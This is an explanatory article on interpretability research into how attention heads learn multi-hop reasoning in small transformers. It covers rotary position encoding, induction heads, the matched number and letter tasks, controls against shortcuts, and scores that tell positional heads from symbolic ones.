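# How attention heads learn multi-hop reasoning in synthetic tasks

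## Attention heads, rotary position encoding and multi-hop tasks

A multi-hop task is a question that takes several lookups, or hops, to answer, each of which uses the result of the one before. Suppose a text states that Ruth is the mother of Paul and that Paul is the father of Ida, and the question is who Ruth's grandchild is. Answering it takes two hops. A reader uses the first statement to find Ruth's child, Paul, and then the second to find Paul's child, Ida.

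Most modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. It is hard to see how heads learn to chain lookups in a large model. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that even a two-hop question would involve too many interconnected heads there to yield much insight, so they trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on made-up chains of facts 23 symbols long. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with twelve layers, also with one head per layer, on two matched tasks, one solved by counting positions and the other by matching symbols.

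In models this small, the experimenter controls every fact in the input and can inspect every weight at every step of training. Having one head per layer also makes each head's role easier to identify, because a computation can't be split between heads in the same layer. Large models have many heads in each layer and may spread a computation over several of them, as Urrutia and colleagues concede. A mechanism found in a small model is therefore a hypothesis about how large models work.

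### One attention head in numbers

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so if x is a token's vector and a is what the attention head produces for it, the new vector is x + a. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Multi-hop tasks depend on it because later layers can use whatever an earlier layer added at a position. After the last layer, a readout matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary item, and the model predicts the item with the highest score.

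Layers usually also contain an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that transforms each position's vector separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

An attention head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The logit between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual type for generating text, each position uses values only from itself and earlier positions.

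Take three tokens, and let the query at the third be (2, 0).

| Position | Key | Logit | e^logit | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

The output for the third token is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (0, 0), or (0.67, 0.09). If that token's own vector was (1, 1), it is now (1.67, 1.09), and most of what arrived came from position 1. Training can sharpen the pattern. A query three times as long, (6, 0), gives logits of 6, 0 and 3 and lifts the first weight to 0.95, at which point the head comes close to copying a single token. Before training, when the matrices hold small random numbers, all three logits lie near zero and each token gets about a third of the weight. (Practical models also divide each logit by the square root of the vector's length,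 which the example leaves out.)

### Rotary position encoding

That calculation doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. If the first two are swapped, their weights swap with them. "Ruth is the mother of Paul" and "Paul is the mother of Ruth" contain the same words, so a transformer needs information about each token's position to tell them apart. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes rotary position encoding, or RoPE, as the standard choice in modern language models. Su and colleagues proposed RoPE in 2021.

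RoPE cuts the query and the key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write x_i for the query at position i, x_j for the key at position j, and R for the matrix that turns every pair by its own angle, one step's worth. RoPE applies R to the query i times and to the key j times, so their dot product is (R^j x_j)^T (R^i x_i). Transposing a rotation reverses it, j of the turns cancel, and what remains is

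logit = x_j^T R^(i−j) x_i

The relative rotation between two tokens depends only on the distance i−j. Two tokens four places apart get the same relative rotation at the start of a text as at the end.

Each pair has its own angle, and the angles form a geometric series. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range as 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token for the fastest pair down to roughly 1/10,000 of a radian for the slowest. The fastest pair completes a full turn in about 6.3 tokens, while the slowest would need some 60,000, which is typically longer than the texts a model trains on.

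Faster angles separate nearby tokens better but work over a shorter range. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, measure how well an angle g separates a token at distance r from one at distance zero by the contrast 1 − cos(gr), which runs from 0 to 2. With g = 1, the contrast is 0.46 for the neighbouring token and 1.99 at distance 3, but it falls to 0.04 at distance 6, where a token is almost indistinguishable from the current one. With g = 0.001, the contrast for the neighbouring token is half a millionth, far too little to pick it out, but the contrast keeps growing until about 3,140 tokens. Wu and colleagues call this limit, π/g, the field of the angle.

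Wu and colleagues also tested which angles result from training. They trained a two-layer network with one head per layer on sequences of 4,096 noisy values, divided into blocks in which the underlying value stayed constant. The network had to predict the token at a fixed offset of 16. They varied only the block length B, from 32 to 2,048. The average angle in the second layer fell as B grew, roughly as 3.02/B. This is close to π/B, the largest angle whose field still covers a whole block. Unlike ordinary language, the task has a single characteristic distance, so they do not predict one best angle for language.

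Researchers disagree about whether slow angles carry position at all. Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, queries and keys are longest in the slowest pairs. They suspect that these pairs carry meaning, because a match of content holds at almost any distance if an arrow barely turns. Wu and colleagues object that a slow angle still changes the logit with distance, only gradually. Karypis and colleagues found evidence for both views when they let training adjust the angles in models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The slowest angles shrank towards zero, as one would expect if content matching works best without rotation. But one pair settled at an angle that completes a full turn over about 2.2 times the training length, and it made a large, almost purely positional contribution to the logits. Half of that turn roughly covers the training length,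 which fits Wu and colleagues' rule for the best angle for dependencies of that span. So some slow pairs seem to serve for matching content and others as a coarse measure of distance.

The dispute matters less in synthetic tasks because their inputs are so short. Over the 17 tokens that Urrutia and colleagues use, the slowest pair rotates by only about 0.002 radians. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, links moderately fast angles to positional heads, whose attention depends on the tokens' positions, and slow angles to symbolic heads, whose attention depends on the tokens' identities.

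Barbero and colleagues prove that, with RoPE, for any query and any chosen distance there is a key that makes the attention weight highest at that distance. They dispute the common explanation that RoPE helps because it makes attention fade with distance. The fading appears when queries and keys are identical constant vectors, but when they are random the expected logit is zero at every distance.

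Barbero and colleagues construct a head that always attends to the previous token by giving every token the same key v and making every query v turned back by one step. By the formula above, the logit at distance r is then proportional to cos((r−1)g), which peaks at r = 1 whatever the tokens are. With g = 1 and v of length 1, the logits at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 0.54, 1 and 0.54, and longer vectors can make the preference arbitrarily sharp. Because the rotation wraps round, the logit at distance 7 is 0.96, nearly tied with the logit at distance 1. They found a head with this pattern in the first layer of Gemma 7B, and they prove that no such head can exist without position encoding.

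### The induction head as a single hop

A previous-token head is half of the best-known mechanism for a single lookup. Strip such family facts down to pairs of names, parent first, and let the input be "Ruth Paul Tom Eva Ruth". The last token is the question, and the answer is the name that followed Ruth earlier on, Paul. A transformer can find it in two steps:

1. A head in one layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "Paul" now also holds the information "preceded by Ruth", and the position of "Eva" holds "preceded by Tom".
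2. A head in a later layer compares the final "Ruth" with this copied information, finds the match at "Paul", and copies "Paul" to the end of the input.

The second head is the induction head, though some researchers use the name for the pair. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain that one layer is not enough because the initial vectors of "Paul" and the final "Ruth" share no information, so a query and a key have nothing to match on. They trained a two-layer network on such pairs, with one head per layer, no MLPs, and learned position vectors instead of RoPE, then identified the mechanism directly from the weights. In the first layer, the large entries in the matrix of scores between positions were just off the diagonal, linking each position to the one before it. In the second layer, the large entries linked each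 token to its own copy, which the first layer had retrieved.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced the induction head in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Olsson and colleagues (2022) traced most of the in-context learning of transformers back to induction heads. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a new association from the input without any change to the weights. An induction head performs one hop, which is the base case for multi-hop tasks. A two-hop question requires a second lookup of the same kind, starting from a name that does not appear in the question and that the model has to find first.

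### Facts in the input and facts in the weights

The question about Ruth comes with the facts needed to answer it, but other two-hop questions require a model to recall the facts from its parameters. To answer "In what year was the composer of *The Magic Flute* born?" a model has to recall that Mozart wrote the opera, and then that he was born in 1756. Guo and colleagues call the first kind in-context multi-hop reasoning and the second in-weight (also called in-weights) multi-hop reasoning. For the second kind, they cite several studies in which large models recall the intermediate facts one after another. Most of what follows concerns the in-context kind.

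In-context tasks also make for cleaner experiments. A large model that answers a reasoning question correctly may have worked out the answer or seen it during training. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these cases in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*. A synthetic task can be designed so that the model almost certainly hasn't seen the answer. Guo and colleagues reshuffle the symbols for every sequence, so a symbol that follows another in one input is no more likely to follow it in the next. Memorising pairs is therefore useless, but the weights can still usefully store the procedure for following a chain.

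### Tools of inspection

Four tools recur in these studies. One is the checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find when a head appears and compare that with when accuracy rises.

An attention map is a grid of a head's attention weights, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. A previous-token head appears as a line just below the diagonal. Hou and colleagues used attention weights as evidence of reasoning steps in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they fine-tuned to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. They tested how well a simple classifier could tell from the weights which numbers were relevant. It scored 6 to 26 before fine-tuning and 77 to 94 after, on a scale where 0 is the level of a randomly initialised model and 100 is perfect. But Barbero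 and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether a high weight means that the attended token matters to the output.

Researchers also use ablation, in which they switch off a component and measure the change in accuracy. When Hou and colleagues removed the heads they had identified in their analysis, accuracy fell markedly. Guo and colleagues skipped all the MLPs in their three-layer model at several stages of training, and accuracy stayed nearly the same, which justified analyzing the attention heads alone.

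The logit lens applies the model's final readout matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, to show which tokens would score highest if that vector went straight to the output. Guo and colleagues used it to track how the third layer of their model changed during training. The value vector of a token at the end of a chain added 0.01 to that token's own score at step 0, 7.14 at step 400 and 11.50 at step 2,000.

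## Building two tasks that differ in the kind of reasoning

Inspecting a trained head can show what it does, but not which feature of the task caused it to learn that behavior. One way to find out is to train the same model on two tasks that differ in a single respect and compare the results. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, Urrutia et al. (2026) designed purely positional and purely symbolic tasks. They could control a transformer's performance by choosing which RoPE angles its heads could access. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia and colleagues extended this approach to a matched pair of multi-hop tasks, the number task and the letter task.

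Inputs in both tasks have the same three parts. The target window comes first and holds the possible answers. The pre-target window follows and holds instructions for the hops. The last token is the query, where the chain starts. The model has to output the token in the target window where the chain ends.

### The number task

The target window holds letters, and all later tokens are numbers. Each number is the count of positions to step back. A solver starts at the query, steps back by the number it finds there, and repeats this until it lands on a letter, which is the answer. If t(p) is the number at position p, a hop leads from p to p − t(p).

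| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | p | q | r | s | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The query at position 8 is a 2, so the first hop leads to position 6. That position holds a 3, so the second hop leads to position 3, which holds the answer, r. Neither of the two 1s lies on this path. The 1 at position 5 would lead to s, and the 1 at position 7 would lead to the 3 and from there to r.

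(The index formula in the paper's appendix leaves out where the last number of the chain stands, and would give q for this input. The rule above agrees with the paper's own illustration, in which steps of 1, 2, 1 and 4 lead to the letter C.)

### The letter task

Here every token is a pair of characters. Pairs in the target window have a letter and a number, such as c2, and all later pairs have two letters. The second letter of a pair matches the first letter of the earlier pair to go to. The chain ends at a letter-number pair, and the whole pair is the answer.

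In the input "c2 a5 d1 ec ba ge", the query is ge. Its second letter is e, and the earlier pair that begins with e is ec. The second letter of ec is c, and the earlier pair that begins with c is c2. So the answer is c2, after two hops. The pair ba, which would lead to a5, is not on this path.

Swapping ec and ba doesn't change the answer, because ge still leads to ec and ec to c2. In the number example, swapping the 3 with the 1 before it does change the answer, because the query then leads to a 1 at position 6, which leads to a 3 at position 5, which leads to q.

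### The dataset and the model

For each task, Urrutia and colleagues generated 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens: eight in the target window, eight in the pre-target window and the query. The sequences are divided equally among those that require one, two, three and four hops. Within each group, they balanced the answer's value and its position in the target window. They used 432,000 sequences (90%) for training, 2,400 (0.5%) for validation and 45,600 (9.5%) for testing.

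| | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| Target window | 8 letters | 8 letter-number pairs |
| Pre-target window | 8 numbers | 8 letter pairs |
| Query | 1 number | 1 letter pair |
| Letters available | 120 | 8 |
| Numbers available | 16 | 8 |
| Distinct tokens | 136 | 128 |
| Possible answers | 120 | 64 |

The 120 "letters" of the number task are the 26 ordinary letters and 94 two-character combinations, from aa to dp, each counted as a single symbol.

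Memorising whole sequences would help the model little. Eight letters out of 120 and nine numbers out of 16 combine in about 3 × 10²⁷ ways. Even if only a tiny fraction of these have a valid path, a test sequence is almost certainly new to the model.

Both models follow the design of GPT-J, an open decoder-only transformer from 2021 that uses RoPE. They have 12 layers, and each token's vector has 128 entries. If each hop takes one layer, a chain of four hops needs only four of the 12.

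A language model normally learns to predict every token of its training text. In these tasks, only the answer counts towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In the number task, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 120 letters has a loss of 4.79. A model that has learned only that the answer is one of the eight letters in the input has a loss of 2.08. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct letter approaches one. Because intermediate results don't count towards the loss, the model must learn from final answers alone that the 2 in the example leads to the 3.

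### Does only the kind of reasoning differ?

Urrutia and colleagues call the two tasks structurally equivalent and attribute the differences between the trained models to the kind of reasoning each task requires. That inference relies on four premises:

1. The inputs have the same structure in both tasks.
2. Neither vocabulary is harder to learn than the other.
3. The two models went through the same training, and differences between them are not due to chance.
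4. One task calls for positions and the other for identities.

The two tasks match exactly in layout, length and mix of hop counts. We can use a graph to check whether their chains match too. *Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote et al., 2026) models multi-step reasoning with graphs. In its example, Mary picks up a football and then goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. Each sentence is a node, and the two nodes are linked because both sentences mention Mary. If a matrix A records the links and X holds the information at each node, AX gives the information that reaches each node after one hop, and A²X gives the information that reaches it after two.

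In the two matched tasks, a link runs from each instruction to the token it leads to. The number input "p q r s 1 3 1 2" has links from position 5 to 4, from 6 to 3, from 7 to 6 and from 8 to 6. The letter input "a1 b2 c3 d4 fd ec ge he" has the same links: fd leads to d4, ec leads to c3, and both ge and he lead to ec. Both inputs therefore have the same matrix A and the same chain from position 8 through 6 to 3. The tasks differ only in whether a token encodes its link as a distance or as a shared letter.

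But the value of a number query, unlike that of a letter query, indicates whether a single hop is enough. In a 17-token input, the target window ends nine places before the query, so a number query that needs only one hop must be between 9 and 16, and one that needs more hops must be between 1 and 8. If a model learns one-hop number questions separately from the longer ones, this clue may be part of the reason.

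**Vocabulary.** The two vocabularies are close in size, at 136 and 128 tokens, but they require the model to learn different things. Each letter pair is a single token, so the model receives ge and ec as unrelated entries. It has to learn that ge can lead to any of the 16 tokens that begin with e, from ea to eh and from e1 to e8. With 64 letter pairs, there are 1,024 such matches to learn, although a model that discovers the eight underlying letters can derive them all. The number task has 16 instructions, each of which stands for one distance.

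Atomic pairs also explain why the letter task has such a small alphabet. The number of letter pairs is the square of the number of letters, so 26 letters would require 676 pairs. The answers also differ in frequency. With balanced values, each of the 120 letters is correct about 3,600 times in the training set, and each of the 64 letter-number pairs about 6,750 times.

These differences could affect how many training steps a model needs, when its heads appear, and how it performs in tests on longer chains and longer inputs. Urrutia and colleagues acknowledge that longer steps eventually use up the 16 numbers, and longer chains use up the eight letters. They suggest larger vocabularies, or vocabularies built from parts, to separate the effects of input length, hop length and vocabulary size.

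The vocabulary matters less for the question of which kind of head each task needs, because the researchers prove part of the answer. Swapping two letters in the target window can change the answer to a number question, but it doesn't change the output of a one-layer model with a purely symbolic head. When the answer does change, the model must get one of the two inputs wrong, whatever the vocabulary size. They also prove a corresponding limit for purely positional heads on the letter task.

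Both tasks use the same model design, dataset size, split and loss. Training took 28.5 minutes on the number task and 26.5 minutes on the letter task. The paper does not give the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers trained only one model per task. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to a different mechanism. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. An induction head needs heads in two different layers, so there are three ways to form one, and the starting weights determined which of the three formed. For some starting weights, a small change was enough to alter the outcome. The exact layer or training step at which a head appears in a single run may therefore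 depend on that run's starting weights.

The letter task can be solved from token identities alone, but the number task requires both identities and positions. In the number task, a model has to read the number at its current position to take a hop, and it has to recognise that it has reached a letter in order to stop. Only the search for the next token ignores the identities of the other tokens. Urrutia and colleagues found that the number model used both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter model used only symbolic ones.

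### Controls against shortcuts

A model can sometimes find correct answers without following the chain. Training reinforces any method that lowers the loss, so a shortcut in the data can delay the heads researchers want to study or keep them from forming. Four controls against shortcuts are common in synthetic multi-hop tasks.

#### A unique path

Suppose the letter example contained a second pair beginning with e: "c2 a5 d1 ec ea ge". Now ge could lead to ec and on to c2, or to ea and on to a5. If the most recent match were always the correct one, the model would have to learn to prefer nearby tokens, which would add a positional element to a task meant to be symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues include only sequences with a well-defined, unique path. Their formal definition of a letter hop allows several matching pairs if they are identical, since they all lead to the same place. In the number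 task a hop can't be ambiguous, but a number that is too large would lead past the start of the input.

Requiring a unique path gives away some information about the answer in the letter task. A four-hop chain uses four different letters to find its next pair. Three of them begin pairs in the pre-target window, so no pair in the target window may begin with those three. The fourth begins the answer pair. That leaves four letters for the other seven target pairs, and at most three of those letters can begin exactly one pair. If the answer pair appears only once, a model that guesses among the target pairs whose first letter occurs just once will be right at least a quarter of the time without following any hops, compared with an eighth of the time for a blind guess among all eight pairs.

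This guess falls far short of full accuracy, but it might raise accuracy early in training. Urrutia and colleagues cite work by Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) in which a model developed similar early heuristics on a multi-hop task that required tracing the values of variables. Those heuristics remained in the first layers, while the systematic tracing mechanism developed gradually in deeper ones.

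#### Fresh labels in every sequence

Balancing the answers keeps the model from skipping the last hop. Each of the 64 letter-number pairs is the answer equally often, so c is as likely to come with a 5 as with a 2. If c came with a 2 in every input, a model that had reached ec could answer c2 without using the target window.

Musat and colleagues calculate what happens when a model can answer some questions from memory. They study a two-layer attention-only transformer that has to complete pairs of tokens, and distinguish two shares of the data. Let f be the share of questions about rare tokens, which the model never sees twice. Among the remaining questions, let v be the share in which a familiar token has an unfamiliar partner. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the training signal for the induction head shrinks to

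f + (1 − f) v

of its original strength. With f = 0.1 and v = 0.1, this is 0.19, so the induction head gets less than a fifth of the signal. With entirely fresh labels f is 1, and the signal keeps its full strength. The formula is exact only in the limit of a large vocabulary and complete memorisation. In their experiment, the model did memorise first, and the parts of the induction head began to grow noticeably only afterwards.

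A task that tests facts stored in the weights can't use fresh labels, because the model has to memorise those facts. For a two-hop task of this kind, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) instead divides the bridge entities (the intermediate answers that link the two hops) into separate groups. Each first-hop relation occurs only with bridge entities from its own group, which reduces spurious shortcuts from one relation to another.

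#### Distractor chains

Without ba, the letter example would read "c2 a5 d1 ec ge", and c would be the only letter in the target window that also appears as the second letter of a later pair. A model could answer c2 by looking for that overlap and ignoring the query. With ba in the input, both a and c appear in later pairs, so the model must follow the chain from ge to choose between them. Both matched tasks contain many such off-path tokens. A four-hop chain passes through three of the eight pre-target tokens and leaves five off the path, while a one-hop chain leaves all eight.

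Benchmarks for large language models place their distractors more deliberately. For a true chain of N hops, *CRiT-QA* (2026) generates N distractor chains, each leaving the true chain at a different hop. Suppose again that Ruth is the mother of Paul and Paul is the father of Ida. One distractor could leave at the first hop, making Ruth the teacher of Tom and Tom the neighbour of Eva. Another could leave at the second hop, making Paul the teacher of Max. A model that matched names but ignored the relations between them could end up at Eva or Max instead of Ida.

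The order of the facts can also be a clue. If a text always lists them in the order of the chain, the answer is always in the last relevant fact. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) therefore puts the facts of a chain out of order, for example second, third, first, and fills the gaps between them with shuffled distractors. The number and letter tasks don't vary the order like this. Every hop leads backwards, which suits a decoder-only transformer, so the tasks don't show how a model would handle a chain that alternates between forward and backward hops.

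#### A balanced answer position

Random generation can place the answer in some positions more often than in others. Suppose the target window is "p q r s", followed by four numbers, each between 1 and 4. The final hop of a chain can reach s from any of the four places after it, r from three of them, q from two and p from only one. If all ten of these hops were equally likely, s would be the answer in 40% of the inputs and p in 10%. A model could then score 40% by always copying the last letter before the numbers, without reading the query. When each position holds the answer equally often, this strategy scores 25% here, and 12.5% with a target window of eight.

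Balancing the hop counts also limits how well a model can score by solving only the one-hop questions. If 90% of the questions needed one hop, a model that never learned to chain lookups could still score above 90%. With equal shares of one to four hops, such a model reaches about 34% if it guesses among the eight target tokens on the rest. Researchers can also plot accuracy for each hop count separately, as Urrutia and colleagues do.

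### Block-list tasks

Researchers have studied in-context lookups with many tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether a result about one task also holds for another. Musat and colleagues propose a common description for a large group of them, the block-list task. The input is a list of blocks, each a short run of tokens, and the model has to predict the token that comes after the last block. Three well-known tasks have this form.

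| Task | Example input | Answer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | [a b] [c d] [a] | b | Find the earlier a and copy what follows it |
| k-hop induction, here with k = 2 | [b c] [a b] [d e] [a] | c | Find what follows a, then find what follows that |
| In-context n-grams, here with n = 3 | [a b c] [a d e] [a b] | c | Find the earlier block that starts with both a and b |

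Associative recall is the single lookup that an induction head performs. In k-hop induction, the result of one lookup becomes the query for the next, as in the multi-hop tasks. In-context n-grams instead require each lookup to match more than one token, because matching the token *a* alone would leave two candidates.

Their theory also requires two symmetries in the data. First, in the basic case, renaming the tokens consistently throughout an input and its answer must leave the example valid, so that "a b … a" is followed by b for the same reason that "u v … u" is followed by v. If a task has fixed relations between tokens, the renaming must preserve them. Second, each block's position is shifted at random, as if an unknown number of irrelevant words stood between it and its neighbours, so distances carry information only within a block.

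For tasks of this kind, Musat and colleagues prove that training can be much simpler than the number of weights suggests. They find a small set of directions in weight space, each corresponding to an elementary action such as attending to the previous position. If the weights start as a combination of these directions, they remain one throughout gradient descent on the whole data distribution. A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 such directions.

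The number task doesn't belong to this class because it lacks both symmetries, even though its input is a list of tokens with an answer at the end. Exchanging 2 and 3 in "p q r s 1 3 1 2" gives "p q r s 1 2 1 3". The query now leads to the 1 at position 5 and from there to s, but the answer would still be r if renaming numbers had no effect. Adding an irrelevant token x after s in the original input also changes the answer from r to s, because the 3 is then one place further from r.

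Treating the whole input as one block would preserve the distances, but the numbers still could not change places. The proof also shows that the average gradient is zero for any weight that links a token's identity to a position when both symmetries hold. The number task requires such a link because a model has to turn the token 2 into a step of two places.

The letter task comes much closer. Swapping c and a throughout turns "c2 a5 d1 ec ba ge" into "a2 c5 d1 ea bc ge", and the answer correctly becomes a2. Irrelevant tokens between the pairs would not change the answer. If each pair were two separate tokens, the task would be almost exactly k-hop induction. In that case, e leads to the block [e c], c leads to [c 2], and the result is 2.

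With atomic pairs, each block is a single token, and the model has to store in its weights that ge can lead to ec. The main version of the theory assumes that each common token has exactly one fixed partner, whereas ge has 16. An appendix extends the theory to arbitrary relations between tokens, which covers the letter task's matching rule. The theory still assumes that the blocks are shifted at random, but Urrutia and colleagues keep the target window at the same eight positions. The theorem is also for a transformer that adds position vectors to its inputs, while the model trained on the letter task uses RoPE.

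## Positional heads and symbolic heads

The number task seems to need a head that counts positions, and the letter task seems to need one that compares symbols. In a 2025 paper, Urrutia and colleagues proposed a way to test any trained head for either behavior. They rearrange the earlier tokens and check whether the head's attention stays at the same positions or follows the tokens.

### Two definitions

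Suppose the tokens "p q r" come before the query. The table shows the logit that two heads would give to each token at each position.

| Token | Head A, position 1 | Head A, position 2 | Head A, position 3 | Head B, position 1 | Head B, position 2 | Head B, position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| r | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the input "p q r", both heads produce the logits 0, 3 and 1, so their attention maps are identical. On "q p r", head A produces the same logits as before, so it now attends mostly to p. Head B produces 3, 0 and 1, so it still attends mostly to q.

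Head A acts positionally and head B acts symbolically. Both terms are defined using L(k, j), the logit that the query gives to key vector k at position j, where k and j range over the earlier keys and positions. A head acts positionally on an input if L(k, j) depends only on j, so permuting the keys leaves the logit at each position unchanged. It acts symbolically if L(k, j) depends only on k, so each key keeps its logit when it moves to another position.

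The constructed previous-token head described earlier gives every token the same key, so it acts positionally on every input. A head without position encoding acts symbolically on every input, because its logit is a plain dot product that does not include the position j.

The definitions apply to a head only on a particular input and from a particular query position. On the input "a a a a", all the key vectors in the first layer are equal, so even a head that matches symbols on other inputs acts positionally on this one. If that head also has no position encoding, it satisfies both definitions and gives every earlier token the same logit.

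### The exclusion principle

A head can satisfy both definitions only by spreading its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. It acts positionally if all the values in each column of the table are the same, and symbolically if all the values in each row are the same. If both are true, every value in the table is the same.

Urrutia and colleagues call this the positional-symbolic exclusion principle and prove a version of it for heads that only come close to both definitions:

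Var(λ) ≤ P + S

Here λ is the list of logits for the earlier tokens, and Var(λ) is their variance. P is the average squared change in the logit at a position when a permutation puts another key there. S is the average squared change in a key's logit when a permutation moves the key to another position. P is zero for a positional head and S is zero for a symbolic one. If both are small, the logits can't differ much from each other.

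The proof compares any two logits in two steps. To get from the logit of A at position 1 to that of B at position 2, it first replaces A with B at position 1, then moves B to position 2. P measures changes from replacing the symbol, and S measures changes from moving it. The two logits can be far apart only if at least one of these changes is large. The square of the sum of the two changes can be as much as twice the sum of their squares, but the variance is half the average squared difference between two randomly chosen logits, so the factors of 2 and 1/2 cancel.

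For example, let A have a logit of 3 at position 1 and 2 at position 2, and let B have 1 and 0. On the input "A B" the logits are 3 and 0, with a variance of 2.25. One of the two permutations changes nothing, and the other swaps A and B. The swap changes the logit at each position by 2 and the logit of each key by 1. Averaged over both permutations, P is 2 and S is 0.5, so the bound is 2.5.

The bound excludes the query token's logit for itself. A head that puts almost all its weight on the current token can therefore nearly satisfy both definitions without spreading its attention over the whole input.

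### How the scores work

Trained heads rarely satisfy either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. They use attention weights for this, not logits, and proceed in four steps:

1. Divide the input into blocks and calculate the average attention weight in each. A block can be a whole sentence or a single token.
2. Swap two blocks, and record the average weights at their two locations before and after the swap.
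3. Compare the two pairs of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The positional score compares the weights after the swap with those before it. The symbolic score compares them with the earlier weights in reverse order.
4. Average the results over many swaps, giving more weight to swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention.

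Suppose two blocks have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the weights stay in the same positions when the blocks swap. The positional score is 1. The symbolic score is 0.47, which is the dot product of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), 0.32, divided by the product of their lengths, 0.68.

| Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.47 |
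| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.47 | 1 |
| (0.98, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02) | 1 | 0.04 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

Behavior is equally positional in the first and third rows, but the symbolic score is far lower in the third. So the lower of a head's two scores depends on how concentrated its attention is. The last row shows why untrained heads, whose attention is almost uniform, score high on both.

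The two scores can't both be low. Since attention weights are never negative, the two scores for any swap add up to at least 1, and so do their averages. A head that attends to one block before the swap and splits its attention equally between the two blocks afterwards gets 0.71 for both scores.

In step 4, each swap gets a weight from a softmax over the differences in attention, divided by a temperature τ, and the scores can depend heavily on τ. For example, a perfectly positional head might give 0.85 of its attention to one of 16 earlier tokens and 0.01 to each of the others. Only 15 of the 120 possible swaps involve the attended token. The other 105 exchange tokens that get equal attention, so they score 1 on both measures. With τ = 1, these uninformative swaps get most of the weight and the head's symbolic score is 0.76, compared with 0.025 when τ = 0.1. The definition doesn't fix τ,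 so a score is hard to interpret unless τ is reported.

### Pure heads

In their study of the number and letter tasks, Urrutia and colleagues call a head pure once one of its scores has settled high enough and the other low enough. They measure the scores at the last token, treat every token as a block, and average over many inputs. They count pure heads at two thresholds, γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. The stricter threshold shifts the curves of these counts slightly in time but doesn't change their shape.

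The paper doesn't spell out the rule that contains γ. One natural reading is that the lower score must be at most γ and the higher at least 1 − γ. The second condition would then be redundant, because the scores add up to at least 1. For a head whose attention never moves, a symbolic score of 0.1 on a swap means one token gets about 20 times as much attention as the other, and a score of 0.05 means about 40 times as much. On this reading, a pure head must attend sharply as well as consistently.

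### Scores in large language models

Urrutia and colleagues first applied the scores to five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used the binding task, which tests whether a model can match names with attributes. Each input contained 256 statements (the blocks), such as "Alice likes the color Red", and ended with a question about one person's color. They picked nine evenly spaced statements, asked about each in turn, and made nine swapped versions of the input for each question.

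In Gemma-2-2B, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, while heads in late layers tended to be more symbolic. Symbolic behavior predominated when the answer was in the first statement, but positional behavior gradually overtook it as the answer moved towards the last.

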